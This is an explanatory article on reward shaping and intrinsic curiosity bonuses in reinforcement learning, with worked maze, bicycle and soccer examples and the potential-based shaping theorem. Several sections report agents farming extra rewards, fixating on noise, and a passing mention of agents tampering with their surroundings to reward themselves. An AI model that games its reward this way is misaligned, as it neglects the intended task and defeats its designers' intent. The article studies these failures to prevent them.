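# Reward shaping and intrinsic bonuses, and how reinforcement learning agents exploit them

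## What shaping rewards and intrinsic bonuses are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, calculated by a rule that the system's designer chooses. In many tasks, a rule that rewards exactly what the designer wants does so too rarely for the agent to learn quickly, or at all. Designers therefore often add an extra reward that the agent receives more often. A shaping reward is an extra reward for progress that the designer recognises as useful, while an intrinsic bonus is one for encountering something new or surprising. These extra rewards have let agents learn tasks they previously couldn't, but some agents have collected the extra reward and neglected the task.

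### States, actions and returns

A small maze can illustrate the basic terms. The maze is an open four-by-four grid of cells, with the start in the north-west corner and the exit in the south-east. The *state* is the cell the agent is in, and the *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. The *task reward*, R, is 1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for every other move. Reaching the exit ends the attempt, or *episode*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each move in each cell.

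A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, also includes the probabilities with which one state follows another. Here they are all 0 or 1, though a slippery floor would change that. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) sets out the model in full. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

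Learning aims to raise the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the shortest route through the maze takes six moves and has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, while a ten-move route has a return of only 0.39. If γ were 1, a six-move route and a six-hundred-move route would both have a return of 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter one. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return from every state. There can be several optimal policies, since twenty different six-move routes cross this grid and all are equally good.

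The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward. Under an optimal policy, a cell beside the exit has value 1, a cell two moves away has 0.9, a cell three moves away has 0.81, and so on down to 0.59 at the start. An agent with these numbers could find its way to the exit from any cell by looking one move ahead.

### Sparse rewards

The agent begins without the values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each move it corrects the estimate:

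Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero. As long as r is zero too, the bracket contains 0 + 0 − 0, so the agent learns nothing, however long it wanders. When it first reaches the exit by chance, the estimate for that last move rises. On a later visit, some of that rise passes one cell back, and over many episodes the values spread from the exit to the start. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have the same problem before the first success, because they strengthen actions according to the return that followed, and every return so far is zero.

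Random moves soon reach the exit of a sixteen-cell grid, but their chance of success falls quickly as the distance grows. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) tested agents in a maze from the video game Doom where the only reward was 270 steps from the start by the best route, or 350 in a harder version. An agent picking at random among four actions has less than a 1 in 10¹⁶² chance of producing any particular sequence of 270 actions. Many other sequences also reach the goal, so the real odds are much better, but still too low to rely on. In a nine-room maze from *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents given only the goal reward did not find it in any trial.

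Rewards that appear this seldom are *sparse*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists two related defects. A reward is delayed if it comes long after the actions responsible for it, and coarse if it scores a whole attempt without showing which steps helped. The reward in chess is delayed and coarse but not especially sparse, since every game ends in some result. The problem is worse in the maze, because most early attempts may produce no information at all.

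### Adding another reward

The usual remedy leaves the task reward in place and adds to it:

R′ = R + βF

F is the extra reward and β ≥ 0 is its weight. The learning algorithm is unchanged except that its update uses R′ in place of r. If F is 1 for every move that brings the agent nearer to the exit, the estimates begin to change within the first few moves.

This F is a *shaping reward* because it rests on the designer's knowledge of the task, in this case where the exit is. The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for building up a behaviour by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. He first did this by hand in 1943, when he and two students taught a pigeon to bowl, and the term first appeared in print in his 1951 article "How to Teach Animals", as Peterson recounts in *The World's First Look at Shaping*.

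An *intrinsic bonus* is calculated from the agent's own experience. In the maze, F could be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has entered the cell. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. It requires no knowledge of the exit and would work unchanged in any other maze. Designers have tried many such formulas. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates bonuses for prediction error or uncertainty, which reward the agent when its model of the world does badly, from bonuses for novelty, which reward it for reaching states it has not yet visited in the current episode.

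*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that nearly all intrinsic bonuses depend on more than the current state and action, and often on the agent's entire training history. A shaping reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state turns the maze into another Markov decision process with its own optimal policies, but a history-dependent bonus generally does not (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024, *BAMDP Shaping*). The bonus for the same move can fall from 1 to 0.1 after a hundred visits, so the policy that would collect the most R′ can change during training.

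Researchers use these terms loosely. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* treats intrinsic motivation as a branch of reward shaping, and Lidayan and colleagues analyse the two together as "pseudo-rewards". The task reward is often called the *extrinsic reward*, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines by its direct relation to the task objective. Some methods replace R with a learned reward, but Bahrpeyma uses "shaping" only when R remains as part of a sum.

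Whatever the source of F, the agent receives a single number. A reward of 0.3 changes its estimates in the same way whether it came from reaching a goal, from a hint about the route or from a bonus for novelty. Only the designer distinguishes the purpose from the help, by training the agent on R′ and then judging it on R.

### When the sum misleads

A policy that maximizes R′ need not do well under R. Lidayan and colleagues note that optimal policies for the combined reward are generally not optimal for the original one. The maze shows how this can happen and how much can depend on the weight.

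Suppose F is 1 for each move that brings the agent nearer to the exit and 0 for any other move, with γ = 0.9, β = 0.1 and no limit on episode length. An agent in a cell beside the exit earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 by leaving the maze. It could instead step back for a reward of 0, step forward again for 0.1, and repeat. Pacing forever has a return of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …), or about 0.47. Leaving has the higher return, so the extra reward does not keep the agent in the maze.

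If β rises to 0.3, leaving gives a return of 1.3 under R′, while pacing gives about 1.42. The best policy under R′ is then to walk straight to the cell beside the exit and pace there forever, which gives a task return of zero. The switch happens at a β of about 0.27, although F rewards the same thing above and below that value and looks equally sensible. Penalizing the agent for each step away from the exit would stop the pacing in this example, and the 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping turned a related idea into a general guarantee.

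The threshold of 0.27 was easy to calculate because the maze is tiny and its solution is known. In a task that actually needs an agent, the calculation would require the solution that training is supposed to find. Designers mostly pick β by trial. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they typically fix it by hand, even though its value can strongly affect learning and the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and states. An untuned value can still work. On five Atari video games with sparse rewards, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* weighted the game score at 1 and a curiosity bonus at 0.01, and the bonus improved performance in four.

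### A worse final policy, or slower learning

The pacing agent ends up with a worse final policy. More training does not help, because the agent has already learned the behavior that R′ rewards. A better learning algorithm would only find the pacing sooner. This is why Lidayan and colleagues, who call this outcome reward hacking, expect the risk to grow as algorithms become more powerful.

An extra reward can also harm training without changing the best policy. Suppose the maze has a large empty wing next to the start, and the agent earns the 1/√n bonus for visiting cells. Every unvisited cell in the wing gives a large bonus at first, so the agent may tour the whole wing before it goes near the exit. The bonus fades as visits accumulate, and eventually the task reward determines the agent's behavior. The agent ends with the right policy but has wasted a lot of time.

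Some exploration of empty rooms is worth rewarding, though. In Lidayan and colleagues' analysis, information has value when it allows a higher return later. Searching an empty corridor therefore has value because it narrows down where the exit can be, while studying the pattern on the floor tiles has none, however much the agent learns from it. A bonus guides exploration well to the extent that it matches this value, and it can be too high or too low. Lidayan and colleagues mention agents that were rewarded for accurate predictions and sat in front of a blank wall, where every prediction comes true.

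The two harms are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. A proof that an extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged gives no bound on how long the agent takes to find one. In practice, the harms can be hard to tell apart. If an agent needs a billion moves to get past a distraction but training stops after a million, its designer sees a failed agent, just as if the reward had changed the optimal policy. A bonus that slightly distorts the best policy may still be worth using if the agent would otherwise never reach the goal, as in the nine-room maze.

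### Surprise that learning removes, and surprise that it does not

Many intrinsic bonuses reward agents for surprise, in the hope that a surprised agent has something to learn. It does when the surprise comes from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove, but not when it comes from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is due to randomness in the world and remains no matter how much data the agent collects.

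Nobody can predict the last sentence of an unread book, but this uncertainty is epistemic because reading the book removes it. The uncertainty in a fair coin toss is aleatoric, since the next toss is just as hard to predict after a thousand tosses. The two kinds can look identical from outside. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use the example of asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can resolve the doubt by looking the word up in a dictionary.

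A single coin can carry both kinds, as *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains with a coin that someone has just been handed. The result of the next toss is random, and the coin's bias is unknown too. The two parts separate neatly in a formula. Let p be the true probability of heads, and let a forecaster estimate it as the share of heads in n past tosses. Scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0, the expected squared error of the forecast for the next toss is

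p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n

For a fair coin this is 0.25 + 0.25/n. The error is 0.275 after ten tosses and 0.25025 after a thousand. The 0.25/n term is the epistemic part of the error, which shrinks with more tosses, and the constant 0.25 is the aleatoric part.

The border between the two depends on the forecaster. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin in the air could predict how it lands better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model. So the same event can be pure noise to one agent and a learnable pattern to another with better sensors or a richer model.

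Suppose the start cell of the maze also contains a fair coin, tossing it is a fifth action, and F is the agent's squared prediction error. Once the agent has learned the maze, it can predict the results of its moves, so they earn no bonus. But F stays at 0.25 for each toss, however good the agent's model becomes. Tossing the coin forever is worth 0.25β/(1 − 0.9), or 2.5β, which is more than the 0.59 for walking to the exit when β exceeds about 0.24. The best-known version of this problem is the "noisy TV", a screen of constantly changing random images that can keep a curious agent watching long after there is nothing left to learn.

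## The first curiosity rewards and the problem of noise, 1991 to 2013

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced curiosity rewards and identified their problem with noise in two conference papers in 1991. In one, he rewarded an agent for being surprised. In the other, he explained why such an agent would get stuck on random events and proposed rewarding it for learning instead.

### Rewarding errors, then rewarding improvement

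Schmidhuber's agents consist of a controller, which chooses the actions, and a *world model*, which learns to predict what the agent will observe next. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, gave the controller a reward whenever the world model was wrong. In the simplest version the reward is proportional to e, the error of the latest prediction:

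F = e

A standard learning algorithm then steers the controller towards situations that the model predicts badly. The model learns from these situations, so its error falls, and the reward falls with it. The controller gets "bored", in Schmidhuber's word, and turns to something the model cannot yet predict.

This works only if the error falls. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that in a partly random world the controller will settle on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep collecting reward there, although the model will not improve. He later called the original design optimistic on this point. In his 2010 review, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, he added that a predictor with too little computing power causes the same problem as real randomness, because its errors also stay high.

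His remedy was to reward the change in the error. A *confidence module* estimates how wrong the world model is likely to be in the present situation. The agent makes an observation, both modules learn from it, and the reward is the difference between the old estimate and the new one:

F = ê(before) − ê(after)

If the estimated error rises, the reward is negative. The controller maximizes the discounted sum of these changes, plus any task reward.

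To compare the two formulas, suppose an agent can watch either a light that flashes in a fixed rhythm or repeated tosses of a fair coin. The model's error on the light is 0.5 after one observation and halves with each one after that. For the coin, the expected squared error after n tosses is 0.25 + 0.25/n, as before. "Progress" is the drop in error that the next observation brings.

| Observations so far | Light: error | Light: progress | Coin: error | Coin: progress |
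| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.313 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.275 | 0.002 |

Without discounting, an agent given the error reward earns about 1 from a thousand observations of the light and about 252 from a thousand of the coin, so it would watch the coin. With the progress reward, it earns 0.5 from the light and 0.25 from the coin, nearly all of it early on. The coin gives a little reward because the agent can learn that it is fair.

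Schmidhuber tested the progress reward in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly predictable and partly random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on states where its model could improve. The test did not include the error reward, and it measured the model's quality, not success at a task.

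In the 2010 review, Schmidhuber illustrated the difference with a fully predictable dark room and a screen of unpredictable white noise. The screen is full of novelty by the traditional measures of information theory, but an agent rewarded for progress gets no reward from either, because its predictions can't improve. He also described a world where every red box holds a new, easily learned pattern and every blue box holds noise, so the agent only has to learn to open the next red box.

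### Measuring progress

Progress is harder to measure than error. A forecaster who gives heads a 60% chance has a squared error of 0.16 when the coin lands heads and 0.36 when it lands tails. A tail followed by a head therefore looks like progress, though the forecaster has learned nothing. A change of scene can mislead too, because a robot's error drops to almost zero when it turns from a screen of static to a blank wall.

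The sound way to measure a model's improvement is to test the old and new versions on the same data. In Schmidhuber's theory, that data is the agent's entire history, so computing a single reward after a million steps would take two million predictions. He accepted that this took too much computation to do often, and his working systems measured only the recent effects of learning.

One of the 1991 systems shows that the shortcut is sensitive to small design choices. A network learned to predict how much each observation would change the world model's output, and the reward was the size of that predicted change. Suppose the model gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads, then raises that estimate by 0.01 after a head and lowers it by 0.01 after a tail. The average change is zero, so the network learns to predict zero and the agent gets no reward. If the designer instead took the size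 of each change before averaging, the agent would earn 0.01 per toss for as long as the model kept adjusting.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, who worked on robots that learn as children do, objected that comparing a model just before and just after one experience is sensitive to chance and works only if the model learns slowly. Schmidhuber replied that the chance fluctuations cancel out. They do on average, but the larger the model's learning steps, the more experience the agent needs before the average settles.

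Their own method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, divides the situations a robot can meet into regions and tracks the average prediction error in each. The robot prefers actions in the region where its predictions have lately improved most. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, and comparing errors only within a region keeps the robot from being rewarded just for turning to a blank wall, which is easy to predict. According to Schmidhuber, the method's weakness is that it looks only one step ahead, so the robot chooses a small improvement now over a large one that takes several moves to reach.

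Oudeyer and Kaplan also classified intrinsic motivations. *Knowledge-based* rewards depend on what the agent can predict, and include rewards for prediction error and for learning progress. *Competence-based* rewards depend on how well the agent reaches goals it sets itself, and *morphological* rewards depend on patterns in its sensations, such as whether two signals occur together. Schmidhuber thought the classes overlapped, because testing a skill also means comparing a predicted result with the actual one. For the problem of noise, the difference between rewarding error and rewarding progress matters more than the differences between these classes. By 2013, some roboticists were defining artificial curiosity as a reward for learning progress (Ngo et al., 2013).

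### Counting visits

An agent in a small world can avoid measuring predictions altogether and simply count how often it has tried each action. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied an algorithm that chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, R̂ is the average reward it received for doing so, and T̂ is the fraction of those times it ended up in state s′. The sum runs over the possible next states s′.

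The last term, the bonus, has a square root because the margin of error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding it amounts to assuming that every action is about as good as the evidence plausibly allows. As in the maze, the bonus falls from β after one try to 0.5β after 4, 0.1β after 100, and 0.01β after 10,000.

The count does not depend on the action's outcome, so random results do not stop the bonus from shrinking. In the maze with the coin in its start cell, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent already knows the rest of the maze well. One more toss delays the exit by one move, which reduces the exit's discounted value of 0.59 by a tenth, or 0.059. After 287 tosses the bonus is smaller than that, and the agent walks to the exit. If the bonus were the agent's squared prediction error, at the same weight, the agent would never leave.

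Strehl and Littman proved that an agent with this fading bonus makes a bounded number of mistakes. A mistake is a time step at which the agent's policy has an expected return more than ε below the best possible from its current state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

The argument relies on the agent's estimates being optimistic, meaning that with high probability they are at least as high as the true optimal values. If the estimates are also roughly correct, following them is nearly optimal. If they are much too high, the agent is likely to reach an action it has not tried often enough, and trying it supplies the missing experience. There are only so many actions and states, and each action needs a limited number of tries in each state, so the number of mistakes is limited.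 The theorem does not limit when they happen, because the agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the world and will have to learn about it then.

The bound can be enormous. For a closely related algorithm that uses full confidence intervals instead of the bonus, it grows as |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a maze with 16 cells and four moves, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that expression is about a trillion, even though an agent can solve such a maze by moving at random. The bound covers the worst case and is a poor guide to ordinary performance. Strehl and Littman noted that both of their algorithms greatly outperformed Delayed Q-learning in practice, although Delayed Q-learning's bound grows more slowly with the number of states and actions.

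A more serious limitation is that the agent has to recognize a state when it returns to it. A screen of ten by ten black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ different images. If the image is part of the state, nearly every moment is a first visit and the bonus stays at β. Counting therefore protects the agent from random results but not from random scenery. Substitutes for counts that work on images came later. The algorithm must also keep re-solving its model of the whole world as it learns. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) wrote that this computation inhibits the use of such methods on large problems, and offered faster versions that lose little of the guarantee.

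Counting also assumes that the same number of tries is enough everywhere. In 2012, Lopes, Lang, Toussaint and Oudeyer questioned this assumption and replaced the counts with learning progress, which the agent estimates from its own prediction errors. The agent can then keep practicing an action whose results are unexpectedly hard to predict. It can also resume exploring when the environment changes, which counts don't prompt because they only increase.

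### Rewarding information

Schmidhuber and two colleagues put learning progress on a firmer mathematical footing in 1995 by rewarding *information gain*, the distance that an observation moves the agent's beliefs. If P(x) is the probability the agent gave to an event x before the observation and P′(x) the probability afterwards, the gain is

F = Σ P′(x) log₂ [P′(x)/P(x)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the beliefs stay the same. An agent that thought two outcomes equally likely and is now certain of one has gained 1 bit.

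Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described a mathematically ideal curious agent with no task reward, whose only goal was to explore its world optimally. The agent sought entropy, meaning it preferred actions whose results it was least sure of. Orseau proved that it would succeed in deterministic worlds. In a random world, however, "it may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", as he told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. Schmidhuber had warned of this defect twenty years earlier, and his first curious controller had it too.

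Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired it by replacing entropy with expected information gain. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give both formulas for an agent that plans many steps ahead. For a single observation they reduce to

entropy: H = −Σ ξ(x) log₂ ξ(x)

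information gain: I = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(x) log₂ [ν(x)/ξ(x)]

Each ν is a hypothesis about how the world works, and ν(x) is the probability of observing x if that hypothesis is true. The agent's degree of belief in ν is w(ν), and its overall prediction ξ(x) is the average of all the ν(x) weighted by those beliefs. Rearranging the second formula shows that I equals H minus the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The subtraction removes the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and leaves the epistemic part.

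Suppose the agent can either toss a coin it knows to be fair or open a drawer that is equally likely to contain a key or nothing. Both outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, so an entropy seeker has no preference at first. Once it has opened the drawer, it knows what is inside, so it tosses the coin forever. An information seeker expects to gain 1 bit from opening the drawer and nothing from tossing the coin. If the coin were instead equally likely to be fair or two-headed, the first toss would have an entropy of 0.81 bits. An average of 0.5 bits would remain even if the agent knew which coin it had, so the expected information gain would be 0.31 bits.

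Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids traps it could not escape. Orseau explained in the interview that an agent rewarded only for correct predictions might enter such a trap deliberately, because everything there looks the same whatever the agent does.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with a list of hypotheses, possibly infinite, that includes the truth. In the main case, the list contains every random world that a computer program could generate, and simpler worlds start with more weight. No computer can calculate those weights exactly. Leike and Hutter later showed that a program could produce a series of answers that eventually settles on a nearly optimal policy, but nobody running it would know whether it had settled yet. They proved only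 a weaker result for an exactly optimal policy, which leaves open whether a program could find one even in this way.

Such an agent also does not pursue any task. Lattimore's BayesExp, from his 2013 doctoral thesis, explores while the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, and otherwise pursues the task reward. Leike and Hutter explain that the share of time it spends exploring falls towards zero and that its average performance approaches the best possible, as long as its planning horizon does not grow too fast.

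Orseau also argued for rewarding knowledge because an agent cannot fake it. An agent can tamper with its surroundings to give itself ordinary rewards, but it cannot give itself new information this way, because it already knows what it would put there. He thought seeking knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. The argument assumes that the agent calculates its information gain correctly. If the agent uses a rough estimate, it also earns rewards for anything wrongly counted as new information. Even real knowledge may be useless for the task, and Schmidhuber conceded in 2010 that it is always possible to design a world where curiosity worsens performance.

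By 2013, researchers knew in principle how to stop a curious agent from fixating on noise, but the exact methods needed a table of every state or a calculation over every hypothesis. Prediction error required almost no extra computation, because a world model has to calculate it anyway to learn. The researchers who brought curiosity to large neural networks in 2017 went back to using it as the reward.

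## Shaping rewards that agents farmed, and the theorem on safe shaping, 1998 to 2003

The designer of a shaping reward decides in advance which moves will earn it, so it need not attract an agent to random events as a curiosity reward can. But an agent that has earned the reward once can often go back and earn it again. In the best-known cases, a bicycle rode in circles and a soccer player kept touching the ball. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack a particular mathematical form, and proved that rewards with that form never change which policies are best.

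### The bicycle and the soccer player

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn both at once, and a rider that can barely stay upright will almost never reach a distant goal by chance. In their first experiments, they therefore rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal, but they did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

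If the goal lies outside a circle of radius 20 meters, each lap brings the rider 40 meters closer and then takes it 40 meters back. The agent was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalized for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap. Randløv and Alstrøm also noted that a bicycle is very stable when ridden in circles of a certain radius, so the agent could keep going without falling over.

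This reward left out part of what animal trainers meant by shaping. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an animal learning to press a feeding lever. In his example, shaping rewards steps toward the lever and penalizes steps away from it and actions that achieve nothing.

The soccer player had a similar incentive. A robot rewarded only for scoring will rarely get a reward, so its designer adds one for getting the ball, which a player must do before it can score. Parr (2024), in the university lecture *Shaping*, says the resulting agent "vibrates," touching the ball continually and never trying to score. In Parr's account of the bicycle, unlike the original, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning toward the goal risks a fall. An agent could fail that way too, but Randløv and Alstrøm attributed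 the circling to their reward for progress.

The cyclist and the soccer player can both return to an earlier state with more reward than they had before, and they can repeat this until the episode ends.

One possible remedy is to make the extra reward small compared with the reward for scoring, though Parr warns that the balance is hard to find. Andre and Teller found a way to set it when they evolved a team of simulated soccer players. They ranked several kinds of success and gave each its own decimal place in the team's score. Getting near the ball was the least important and counted for less than a thousandth, while outscoring the opponent was the most important, so staying near the ball could never make up for losing. This works when a program scores a whole game at the end. But an agent rewarded for each touch can touch the ball thousands of times, and even a tiny reward may then add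 up to more than the reward for a goal.

### A loop with a net gain

The problem can arise in a world with only three places, A, B and C, and a goal. The agent starts at A, where its only move is to B. From B it can go to the goal, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, or to C, where its only move is back to A. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and looping forever has a return of zero, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal.

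Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, since every route to the goal starts with that move. Going straight to the goal is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. An agent that loops earns the bonus on every third move:

1 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁶ + … = 1/(1 − 0.729) = 3.69

The loop has the higher return, as it would for any bonus above about 0.67. Similarly, the pacing agent in the maze stopped leaving once the weight of its extra reward passed a threshold.

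The natural fix is to take the bonus back when the agent leaves B. Subtracting 1 still leaves the agent a gain of 0.1 per lap, because the subtraction comes one move after the bonus and so counts for only 0.9. To cancel the gain, the designer has to give 0.9 for arriving at B and subtract 1 for leaving it, including when the agent leaves for the goal. An agent that goes straight to the goal then receives 0.9 followed by 2 − 1 = 1, for a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. A lap of the loop gives a return of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Both returns are the same as before the designer added anything.

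Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out of this calculation and make the penalty for leaving equal to the bonus for arriving. This does no harm here when the amounts are small. But if the designer gives a bonus of 10 for arriving at B and a penalty of 10 for leaving, a lap earns 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, the same as with the original bonus, and looping is again the agent's best option.

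| Extra reward | Straight to the goal | Looping forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 for moving from A to B | 2.8 | 3.69 |
| 0.9 for arriving at B, −1 for leaving | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10 for arriving at B, −10 for leaving | 2.8 | 3.69 |

Without discounting, a larger reward at the goal does not help either. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a presentation of the 1999 paper, uses a simplified bicycle task in which the agent loses 1 on every step and gets 100 at the goal. The designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each pair gains 1. After enough pairs, the agent has collected more than 100, or more than any other reward the designer might put at the goal. If each step back also loses an extra 3, a pair loses 2, the usual penalty for two steps.

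### The theorem

The payments at B follow a rule that works for any number of states. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the *potential*, to every state s, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 1 at B and 0 everywhere else. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to the height of the ground. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses reward for going down, and a round trip ends at the height where it began.

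Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of reward, *potential-based shaping*, has *policy invariance*, meaning that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved that for any shaping reward without this form, there are environments and task rewards where the policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is not optimal for the task.

The guarantee follows from adding up the shaping rewards along a path. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

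[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. So do +γ²Φ(s₂) and −γ²Φ(s₂), and every later pair. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum, and some process rewards for language models rely on the same cancellation. Only the two ends remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the path never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the term with γᴺ shrinks to zero. The shaped return is therefore the original return minus Φ(s₀). This is true for every path, so it is also true on average for every policy, even in a random environment. The agent cannot change its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's average return and leaves their order unchanged.

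Besides policy invariance, this argument proves that potential-based shaping preserves the differences between policies' returns. If one policy's return was 0.1 below the best possible, it is still exactly 0.1 below after shaping. Klassen concludes that potential-based shaping also preserves nearly optimal policies, which matters because most training stops before the agent's policy is perfect.

Klassen also proves the result one decision at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With potential-based shaping, this becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the action with the highest value doesn't change.

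Neither proof requires Φ to be sensible. A designer could assign the potentials by rolling dice and the optimal policies would still not change.

Individual shaping rewards can look perverse even though their sum is harmless. Suppose Φ for the bicycle is minus the distance to the goal in meters, and γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still 100 meters away gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 per step, apparently for doing nothing. If it waits forever, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that jumped to the goal in one step would also get 100, as would one that took any slower route there, after discounting. Waiting therefore earns no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, and the waiting agent never collects the task reward.

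### Why no other form is always safe

The converse says that every other shaping reward fails somewhere. To see why, take a shaping reward F that depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters, and suppose the environment has a single end state e. A designer who wants to write F in the potential-based form, with a potential of zero at e, has to set Φ(s) = −F(s, e) for every other state, because no other choice gives the right reward for moving from s to e. If F does not have the required form, this choice gives the wrong reward for some other move. Suppose the move is from s₁ to a different state s₂. Then

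F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) ≠ F(s₁, e)

The left side is the extra reward for reaching the end by way of s₂, and the right side is the extra reward for going there directly. Since the two differ, one can easily invent an environment where the extra reward misleads the agent. In it, these are the only two routes, and the route with less extra reward earns more task reward, by half the difference in extra reward. An agent that maximizes the sum of the two rewards then takes the route that is worse for the task.

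With the bonus of 1 for moving from A to B, the invented environment might let the agent leave directly from A for a task reward of 0.5, or go to B and leave from there for no task reward. Leaving directly is better for the task, but the agent goes through B because the bonus is larger than 0.5. Farming a reward repeatedly is the most conspicuous way to exploit shaping, but this environment has no loop, and a bonus that the agent can collect only once still makes it choose the worse route.

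The converse does not rule out every shaping reward that is not potential-based. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) claim only that "there may exist" transitions and task rewards for which such a reward changes the solution. The 1999 result likewise applies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. In the proof, F is fixed first and the environment is then chosen so that F does harm. A designer who already knows something about the environment may be able to rule that one out.

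In the loop example, a bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B is harmless, because going straight to the goal has a return of 2.3 and looping only 1.85. Even a bonus of 1,000 would be harmless if C were a dead end, because the agent would then cross from A to B only once whatever it did. Each bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in its environment, although neither is potential-based.

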